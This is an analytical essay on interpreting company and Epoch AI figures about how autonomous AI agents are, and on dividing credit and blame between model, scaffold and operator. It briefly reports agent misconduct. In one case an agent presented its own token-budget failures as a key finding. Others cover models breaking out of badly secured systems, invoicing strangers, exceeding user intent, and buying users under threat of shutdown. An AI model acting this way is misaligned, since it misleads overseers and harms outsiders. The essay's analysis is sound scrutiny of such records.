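Companies whose staff use agents all day have records of ordinary runs, including the dull and failed ones that rarely get published. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released figures on how agents work inside the company. The agents were doing jobs that somebody needed done, so the figures reflect everyday work better than results from a benchmark or a showcase project do. But the staff chose which jobs to hand over and could step in at any time, and each company decided what to count.

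### How OpenAI classified its researchers' tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers the company's whole research organisation. "Researcher" means anyone in it, including managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks they gave to coding agents from January to July. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time each would take a person, so a four-to-eight-hour task is estimated to take a person that long, however quickly the agent does it.

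OpenAI then calculated success rates for the tasks whose outcomes it could establish, and left out of its graph any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose in several of the length groups. However, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

That figure doesn't show how much the interventions mattered. One person may have corrected an error that would have ruined the run, while another only asked for a different colour in a chart.

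Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change a success rate a lot. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 have no clear outcome. The published rate would be 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. OpenAI did not say how many tasks it excluded. Outcomes are usually clearest when a test or a completed experiment determines them, and agents do best on that kind of work, so the published rates are probably too high.

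Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Researchers post technical questions in an internal channel where other teams answer them. The number of posts fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers would probably have kept asking their colleagues if the agents' answers had usually been wrong. But very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning.

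OpenAI concluded that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows plenty of help along the way, so meeting it doesn't mean the system can finish such a task unattended.

### Success without help

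The sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", appeared on 18 November. It reported how often agents succeeded with no human intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

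This measure is much stricter than one that also counts success with help. If over half of the successful longer tasks in October had involved an intervention, as in the earlier data, more than 70% of all the longer tasks would have succeeded with or without help. The real figure may be lower, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports and newer models may need less help.

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says agents failed the other 75% of these coding tasks, but they probably completed some of them after a person stepped in.

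OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole rise since March. The change in delegation could even explain all of it. Suppose agents consistently complete 60% of routine two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and 10% of difficult ones. If researchers raised the routine share of what they delegate from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% with no change in the agents.

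The overall rate can also stall or fall while agents improve on every kind of task, because researchers who come to trust agents may hand over harder jobs. OpenAI's September post reports that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks over time, so the published rise may understate the improvement.

Researchers value the agents highly. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They can value the agents despite these flaws because an agent that needs a correction halfway through a day-long task can still save most of the day.

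### Three companies, three measures

Google reached a more cautious conclusion than OpenAI. Its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), even though AI wrote most of the company's production code.

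Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the human working time it involves, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

To compare the three figures, it helps to turn Google's around, so that 88% of changes needing a human becomes 12% that didn't.

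| Company | Figure | Share of what | Human help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents | None during the task |
| Google | 12% | Code changes | None |
| Anthropic | 26% | AI research and development work, weighted by human time | Supervision |

All three figures could describe the same company. For example, a week of its research might be work that would take people 100 hours. Researchers give agents ten tasks from that work, each of which would take a person three hours. The agents finish five alone, do most of the work on three more under supervision, and fail at the other two. By OpenAI's measure, the success rate is 50%. By Anthropic's, agents led 24% of the work, because the eight tasks they led account for 24 of the 100 hours. If the week produced 50 code changes and five came from the tasks that agents finished alone, 90%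 needed a human by Google's measure.

So the figures don't show that OpenAI's agents are more independent than Google's, or that Anthropic has automated less of its research than OpenAI. OpenAI's measure leaves out the work that researchers never delegate. Google's covers only code, and it is a percentage of changes, so a one-line fix counts as much as a new system. Each measure is more useful for following one company over time, if the method stays the same.

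### How long agents work between human turns

None of these measures shows how long an agent works before a person says something to it. The most direct published data are still Anthropic's records of Claude Code, in which only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026. OpenAI has instead published total running time, which can make agents look much more independent than they are.

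OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of the company's Codex users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which requires running several agents at once. By October, OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays per person per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher could reach that total by running four agents for eleven and a half hours each, whether they answered each agent every few minutes or left all four alone until evening.

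The June report also estimates that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one Codex request that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated these times from the transcripts, and OpenAI calls them directional rather than exact. The percentage includes users whether or not the agent completed their request, and it counts someone who made one such request the same as someone who makes them daily.

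Spending is an even less direct guide to how much work agents complete. In October, the median researcher's daily agent use would have cost $2,400 at list prices, compared with just over $600 in mid-August. OpenAI attributes such increases partly to more expensive models and to changes in how models and scaffolds behave. In *Research acceleration*, a comment on the September post, Willison (2026) noticed that spending rose steeply from late July and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the increase may reflect that model's price and popularity more than any increase in completed work.

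### Grading by hand at Epoch AI

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's staff grade agents' work by the standards they apply to their own. The tasks are regular Epoch work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and the models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Each task has a rubric listing what a good result needs. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

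In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. All their outputs would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted them. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable, given many examples of Epoch's style, put too much information into a chart.

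Hong reports that the six models Epoch graded in November, including newer versions of both leaders, also fell short of the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

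A model can have a high average score on a rubric without finishing any task. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten on only 14% of its attempts. Some requirements are also harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. A person who knows what is missing may still be able to use the output, which would count as help in OpenAI's records.

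Epoch's choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse. It removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, only tasks they fail will remain. The result also comes from one small organisation with its own house style, and other employers may accept rougher work.

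Even so, Epoch's grading has an advantage over the companies' records because its graders were people who weren't judging their own product. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely partly on AI models to judge AI work. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so such judges may be too generous. It is harder to tell how the companies' interests might skew their records, because a company may want investors to see rapid automation and regulators to see people firmly in control.

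Outsiders can check only what a company lets them see. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI had merged into the public code of Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI tools. On a small but growing fraction of days, one contributor's merged work would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. This suggests that people can produce much more with agents than without them, but it doesn't separate the agents' work from the person's, and the data exclude abandoned changes.

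### Do company records contradict the benchmarks?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from company records that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths that benchmarks imply. He gets the benchmark figure by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon.

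| Source of the longer horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for a matching model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark estimate for the frontier on 1 September, 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. On this view, benchmarks are misleading because they include only tasks that a program can score and so leave out the messiness of real work.

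OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check, because METR's logistic curve has two unknowns and two success rates are enough to fit it. The table uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two length groups on METR's logarithmic scale.

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, so the internal horizon is a reasonable interpretation of OpenAI's data. But this calculation gets the horizon by extrapolation, because neither length group had a success rate near 80%.

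The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest because they compare each company's results with the benchmark estimate for a matching model. The ratios in the last row use the whole frontier, so they may compare a company's everyday results with the estimate for a stronger model than its staff were using. Naam discusses three objections that could weaken even the matched ratios.

### The choice of index

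The Epoch index may be a poor basis for predicting performance on software and research work, because a model's overall score can differ from its scores in particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. An estimate of its coding horizon based on the overall score could therefore be too long.

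A two-point correction is too small to explain the gap, though. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only four points below Astra overall, so the correction is half the difference between two OpenAI models released in the same year. The gap is a ratio of 33, or about five doublings of the time horizon, which would take about 18 months even at METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

METR's direct measurements also support the benchmark side of the comparison. Naam's matched estimate comes to about 6.6 hours if it uses the same 12-minute internal horizon. Kinniment and colleagues put the newest models' 50% horizon at about a working week. If success fell with task length as it did for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about 7.3 hours.

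### Differences between companies

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case records from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company hasn't released records as detailed as OpenAI's, and criticises it for this. Fable 5.1 beat Astra on software engineering, by 167 to 164, and the newer Fable led clearly in Epoch's grading.

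But the matched ratios compare OpenAI's models with their own benchmark results, so a better model at Anthropic can't explain why OpenAI's agents do so much worse at work than their scores suggest. A better Anthropic model would matter for a forecast of the whole industry, where the leading company sets the pace. However, the available evidence suggests the lead is moderate, and Fable 5.2 still didn't meet Epoch's standard on any task.

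### Impossible tasks

Researchers sometimes give an agent a job that nobody could finish alone, perhaps because the idea doesn't work or because the agent needs a password that only a person has. METR's tasks are designed to be solvable. If a share u of the delegated tasks is impossible and the agent succeeds on the rest with probability S(t), the company will record a success rate of

$$P(t) = (1-u)\,S(t).$$

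Impossible tasks sharply lower the measured 80% horizon. If 20% of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed more than 80% of the time, so almost any real agent has an 80% horizon of zero. If 19% are impossible, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's has an apparent 80% horizon of 11 minutes instead of 7.3 hours. That drop is enough to produce Naam's whole matched ratio for OpenAI without any weakness in the agent.

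The objection is much weaker for longer tasks. If 19% of its tasks were impossible, the same agent should still succeed on about 73% of two-to-four-hour tasks, but OpenAI recorded 46%. For impossible tasks alone to explain the recorded rates, nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and about 58% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks would have to be impossible. Researchers who use agents all day would surely stop delegating tasks that were impossible that often.

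### What remains of the gap

Differences in supervision and in how successes are counted could also explain much of the remaining gap between the records and the benchmarks. METR's agents work with nobody watching, whereas an OpenAI researcher can step in as soon as something looks wrong. Some of the runs where a researcher steps in would have recovered unaided, but they don't count as successes without help.

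The human hours may not be comparable either, because METR times outsiders, who can take five to 18 times as long as people who know the code. OpenAI's post doesn't specify whether its estimates assume someone who knows the code. If they do, a task estimated at 12 minutes would take METR's workers between one hour and 3.6 hours, and the matched ratio of 33 would shrink to roughly two to seven.

Agents succeed alone on real research tasks much less often than their benchmark horizons would lead an operator to expect. This is a weaker form of Naam's central observation, and Epoch's hand grading independently suggests the same. Naam's exact ratios are not reliable because they depend on the 80% horizon, where a modest share of impossible tasks can change the result by a factor of 40.

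The claim of slow growth has the same weakness. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's rates, the 80% horizon barely changed between March and October, which fits Naam's account. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in those seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's recent estimate of 3.6 months, but still fast. Changes in what researchers delegate could have raised or lowered either figure, and two length groups are weak evidence for any trend. If the pattern is real, researchers can leave agents alone with longer jobs than they could in March, but still have to check nearly every job.

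## Dividing the result between model, scaffold and operator

A company can use its records to count how often researchers correct an agent mid-task, but those records rarely include the work people do before a run starts or after it ends. An announcement that an agent did something "from a single prompt" can therefore be accurate about the prompt and still leave out most of the human contribution.

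### What the operator contributes

The operator chooses the problem. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where people can check results fairly quickly, such as mathematics. An operator who picks such a problem avoids one of the main causes of failure in long runs. A long list of candidate problems also helps. If agents can solve 1% of 500 open problems, the operator can announce five solutions, while someone who cares about one particular problem has about a 1% chance of seeing it solved.

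Operators can supply background knowledge through the prompt. In November 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi described an unreleased Anthropic paper on code-breaking whose main result seemed to come "entirely from prompting" Claude, according to Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026). That phrase could equally describe a one-line question or weeks in which an expert suggested ideas and rejected bad ones.

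Agents also need tools that give them correct information. Anthropic's *agents in biology* identifies the lack of a reliable way to query biological databases as a bottleneck. If an agent retrieves coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, its conclusions may be worthless, and no simple test will reveal the mistake. The people who build a reliable connection to the data prevent this error before anyone writes a prompt.

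Designing tests can take as much work as building tools. Carlini found that long test reports filled the context window and made the agents building the C compiler lose track of their work. He solved this with test programs that printed a few summary lines and saved the details to files. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, an Ars Technica article, argues that so much preparation makes it dubious to call the agents' work autonomous. That is right about the project as a whole, but the agents wrote the compiler's code without a human programmer working alongside them.

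Money pays for tokens, machines and further attempts. Even brief steering during the run can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent could try eight approaches to a problem, each taking a day, and only one works. Trying them in random order takes 4.5 days on average. An expert who names the right one in a single sentence at the start saves an average of 3.5 days.

Finally, the operator decides which run to show. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task one time in ten and the operator runs it 20 times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is

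$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

An announcement that describes only the successful run would look the same whether the agent's first attempt succeeds 88% of the time or less often. The difference matters to a customer who can afford only one run.

Somebody also has to find the run that worked. A proof checker or a good test suite makes this easy. If the outputs are research proposals, a person has to read all 20, and picking the best takes much of the judgment the agent was supposed to supply.

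The 88% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but in METR's repeated runs agents often succeeded every time or failed every time at a given task. In the extreme case, where every run of a task has the same outcome, 20 runs of one task still have only a 10% chance of producing a success, while an operator who tries 20 different tasks has an 88% chance. The operator's choice of problem can therefore matter more than the extra attempts.

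### Why credit does not divide cleanly

Imagine an experiment in which a weak and a strong model each attempt the same tasks in a plain and a rich scaffold. These success rates are invented:

| | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 30% |
| Strong model | 40% | 80% |

The strong model adds 20 percentage points in the plain scaffold and 50 in the rich one. The rich scaffold adds 10 points for the weak model and 40 for the strong one. If the separate effects simply added up, the strong model in the rich scaffold would succeed 50% of the time (20 + 20 + 10). It actually succeeds 80% of the time, and the difference is called the interaction:

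$$80 - 40 - 30 + 20 = 30 \text{ points}.$$

An interaction like this could arise if the rich scaffold includes an evaluator that finds bugs and only the strong model can fix them. The 30 points require both improvements, so there is no reason to credit one more than the other.

Game theory offers a standard rule for splitting such a total, the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It adds the improvements one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one gains:

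$$\text{model: } \frac{20 + 50}{2} = 35 \qquad \text{scaffold: } \frac{10 + 40}{2} = 25$$

Each improvement's share is its separate effect plus half of the interaction, so the shares add up to the full 60-point rise from 20% to 80%.

Half of the rise needs both the strong model and the rich scaffold, so the shares don't mean that the model produced 35 of every 60 extra successes and the scaffold the other 25. Going back to the weak model lowers the result by 50 points, and going back to the plain scaffold lowers it by 40, so the shares also don't predict what an operator would lose by giving up either one. These losses total 90 points, more than the whole rise. An operator deciding whether to pay for the rich scaffold should use the 40 points it adds for the strong model or the 10 it adds for the weak one, because the scaffold's share of 25 doesn't match its gain with either model.

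The shares depend on where the comparison starts. If it starts with no model instead of a weak one, nothing succeeds until the model is added. The model's share then becomes 60 points and the scaffold's 20, even though the finished system is the same.

How the result divides also depends on the unit of measurement. An operator who repeats the task until it works needs five attempts on average with the weak model in the plain scaffold. The rich scaffold alone reduces that by 1.7 attempts, the strong model alone by 2.5, and the two together by 3.75, which is slightly less than the sum of the separate reductions. Measured by success rate, the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains.

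On CORE-Bench, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 lowered the score by nine points on its own, and so did replacing the team's own scaffold with Claude Code. Making both changes together raised the score by 27 points, which is 45 points above the sum of the separate effects (the interaction). For Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the interaction was only four points. Chance explains part of the difference between the two model pairs, but a scaffold doesn't have one fixed effect that an analyst could subtract from every model's score.

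Including the operator makes the calculation impractical, because the Shapley rule requires a success rate for every combination of contributions. The model, the scaffold and the operator's six contributions make eight, and switching each one on or off gives 256 combinations. Running each combination once would cost about $5 million if each run cost as much as the C compiler, and estimating a success rate takes more than one run. Some contributions also can't be switched off. For example, an expert who already knows which approach works can't choose a problem as if they didn't.

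### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system, whose function is still unknown, in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents had spent 21 hours looking for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from RNA. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), the agents analysed more than 200,000 genetic sequences. One agent noticed an enzyme beside a series of repeated DNA sequences. This pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a major gene-editing method.

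Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls the finding an autonomous discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Much of the public interest depended on that description. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) presented the work as a major advance because the AI had done it mostly on its own.

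Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares Anthropic's public post with the company's more specific technical report. According to the technical report, agents in the first phase searched "without human intervention" and produced written reports, which people then reviewed. In the second phase, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." Human scientists did all the laboratory work. The public post describes the scientists' involvement as only the initial prompt and the lab work, omitting their review of the reports and their direction of the second phase. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to the technical report when he wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

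According to the report, the search used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, or about 227,000 tokens per session. It therefore consisted of many fairly short runs rather than one agent working for 21 hours, and it gave people a large set of findings to choose from. If each session independently had only a 0.3% chance of turning up something worth pursuing, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of the 949 did. Recognising that finding among the other reports would then be a substantial part of the work. How autonomous the search was depends partly on how much of that sorting the agents did themselves.

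Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised two objections, the first about where the idea came from. His team had studied the same enzymes, which it nicknamed "jumbotrons", for four years without publishing the results. The team used Claude for code and manuscripts and shared unpublished findings with it. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), which includes an interview with Mestre, adds that Claude could read parts of the team's Google Drive and Slack messages. Mestre says the two groups found the same genes in the same viruses, but he can't say whether Claude drew on his team's work.

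Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Mestre's findings were unpublished, so the first claim can be true even if Mestre noticed the system before Anthropic did. The other two claims directly address Mestre's suspicion, but outsiders can't check them. The overlap is weak evidence of a leak, because two groups searching the same viral DNA for the same kind of enzyme could easily find the same genes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that "many of us" already knew about these systems.

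Mestre's other objection is that the agents received a narrow biological question and searched a dataset that experts had already computed. Mestre would therefore call the result AI-assisted science even if no information from the team's work had leaked to Claude. On the list of operator contributions, this objection covers the choice of problem, the background knowledge and the preparation of the data.

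Other biologists questioned whether a discovery had taken place. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises the argument, from a widely shared post, that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what the cluster does. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and Anthropic concedes in its report that it has not shown the enzyme to be active.

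The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in Anthropic's headline. Agents searched a prepared dataset without human steering and flagged a pattern that specialists found interesting. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who read the draft paper, said it deserved further investigation. People defined the search, reviewed the results and directed the later analysis.

### A factoring record

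Some encryption is secure because nobody can find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. Cryptographers published one such number, RSA-896, as a challenge. It is 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits, long. Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, describes it in *RSA-896* (2026) as a number "I factored with Claude" on 19 September 2026.

*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the processors that AI companies use to train models. Claude did not find a new way to factor numbers. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running around the clock. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $525,000. Weis used machines that were otherwise idle, which very few people with the same idea and the same model could do.

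Nobody disputes the result, because anyone can multiply the two factors and compare the product with the challenge number. But that check doesn't show who did the work. The factorization required the mathematicians who developed the method, the programmers who wrote the original software, Claude's adaptation of that software, the GPUs, and Weis, who thought the project worth trying.

When every contribution is essential, the Shapley rule divides credit equally, so each share depends on how many contributions are listed. If the adapted software and the GPUs are both necessary and neither achieves anything alone, each gets half the credit. Listing the original software as a third necessary contribution reduces each share to a third, and adding the mathematical method reduces it to a quarter, even though the work is the same.

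Without Claude, a skilled programmer could probably have adapted the software, but more slowly, and perhaps nobody would have thought the effort worthwhile. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu had broken a record that had stood since February 2020 by factoring RSA-260, a number slightly smaller than RSA-896. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Lu used Devin, a coding agent made by Lu's employer, Cognition. Two records in 16 days, with agents from different companies, suggest that coding agents in general had made such projects easy enough to attempt, and that Claude in particular was not essential.

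Public credit follows no consistent rule. Weis shared the credit with Claude. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), an entry in a database of prime numbers, credits Lu with factoring RSA-260 and mentions no AI. A viral post about that record referred to "good old pencil and paper", which led Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, to ask how Lu had really done it. Anthropic's headline about the enzyme credits Claude with the discovery and mentions no scientist. Comparing these descriptions would badly mislead a reader about how much the agents contributed to each project.

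### Responsibility for an agent's conduct

The same problem arises when an agent causes harm, except that people now want a smaller share. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed hacking incidents involving their own models. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (published in English as *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*), Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue that the phrase "runaway model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They attribute the incidents to poor security and add that humanlike descriptions make the software seem more powerful than it is.

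There are good reasons for this view. A company decides what its model can access, who monitors it and when to switch it off. A model can't pay compensation, so blaming only the model leaves the victim with nothing. Describing the model as the one that acted also favours the company, whether the result is good or bad. Praise for "Claude" as a discoverer benefits Anthropic, which sells Claude, while a story about a runaway model can make its developer seem uninvolved.

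However, even when security is poor, the model itself is part of the cause of some conduct. If two models work in the same badly secured system and only one breaks out, poor security made the break-out possible, but a difference between the models explains why only one did it. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models the same instruction to make money, and only one invoiced strangers. Each model ran only once, so this is weak evidence, but OpenAI also found GPT-5.6 Sol more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what a user intended.

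Identifying the model as a cause is useful because it shows who can fix the problem. An operator can reword a prompt or remove a tool, but only someone who controls the model's training can change how it tends to behave. Until they do, every other operator who uses the model needs a warning.

None of this excuses the developer, which trained the model and chose to release it, just as a fault in the brakes doesn't excuse a car maker. So Gebru and Bender's conclusion about responsibility can be right even where "poor security" doesn't fully explain the cause. Responsibility is harder to divide when the developer and the operator are different organisations.

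In another invented example, a careful model breaks the rules in 1% of runs under a mild prompt and 2% under a threatening one, while a careless model breaks them in 3% and 20%. If an operator threatens the careless model and gets the 20% rate, the developer and the operator can blame each other. The developer is right that a mild prompt would have cut the rate to 3%, and the operator is right that the careful model would have cut it to 2%. This may have happened with the agent that bought users for a failing business after its operators threatened to close the company.

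Shares of blame, unlike Shapley shares, don't have to add up to 100%. Two people who each could and should have prevented an accident can both be fully at fault. Many legal systems let a court hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole loss and leave them to split the payment. Applied to agents, that approach would let a victim recover the loss without first proving how much of the harm came from the prompt rather than the training.

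### Better evidence about who did what

The most informative remedy is a crossed experiment, which tests every combination of models and scaffolds on the same tasks. This takes many runs, even when the tasks are short. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace planned 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished. That was enough to test directly for an interaction between model and scaffold, and the interaction was significant. Starace also listed the departures from the plan published beforehand, including a final test that never took place, so readers can tell which choices were made before the results were known.

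Operators of expensive projects can instead remove one contribution at a time from the complete set-up. With eight contributions, that takes nine sets of runs instead of 256. In the example with two models and two scaffolds, this method would give 50 points for the model and 40 for the scaffold. It can't show how the contributions combine, but it can show whether the result would have happened without a particular kind of help, which is usually what people want to know.

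Anthropic could repeat the enzyme search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team shared anything with Claude, or with another company's model. If that model also flagged the repeats, the team's information was not necessary. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, since the model might be weaker. Anthropic could test Mestre's other objection by giving the agents raw sequence data and a broader question. The factoring project would take less computation to study, because researchers could compare the original and adapted software on much smaller numbers.

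Anthropic has removed human help in some of its other tests. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports the company's finding that a version of Claude working alone matched or beat skilled operators at parts of drug design, such as choosing where on a protein a drug should bind and recovering from failed steps. This is better evidence about the model than a project where people could step in at any time, although someone still had to supply the design tools and decide what to test.

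Published logs would settle simpler factual questions, such as what people did during a run, but not what would have happened if they had done nothing. A useful log contains the full prompt and standing instructions, every human message with its timestamp, the versions of the model and scaffold, the money spent and any runs the operator abandoned. For the enzyme search, it would also contain the reports reviewers set aside.

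Logs of agent activity are also much easier to keep than to review. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents. A company that wants to know what its agents did must pay for that review or decide beforehand which events to flag.

Operators can publish the number of failed runs with almost no effort. One success in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 25%, at 95% confidence. That range is wide, but it excludes the high success rate that readers might infer from the successful run alone. If the number of attempts is unstated, almost any rate is possible. Operators should also decide in advance what counts as an attempt, or they can relabel the early failures as practice.

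Mathematicians have begun to use more formal labels. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Google DeepMind, 2026) proposed rating AI-assisted results separately for autonomy and novelty, and publishing a card that records how people and the AI interacted. Separate ratings keep readers from confusing the two, since an agent can solve a trivial problem alone or contribute one step to an important proof. The enzyme search would need an autonomy rating for each phase, because only the first ran without human direction.

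An operator can guide an agent to a solution, put the lessons into a new prompt and run the agent again without intervening. The second run would look fully autonomous, even though the most important human contribution was in the prompt. An autonomy rating should therefore cover the whole project, including earlier attempts.

Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working "in partnership" with Claude. That description is too vague to show what each contributed. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training had earlier set Claude to work on the problem, but that attempt failed. Alpöge's expertise may have made the difference, or the model may have improved between the attempts. A record of who proposed each main step would help to tell these explanations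 apart, and so would having the non-mathematician try again with the model Alpöge used.
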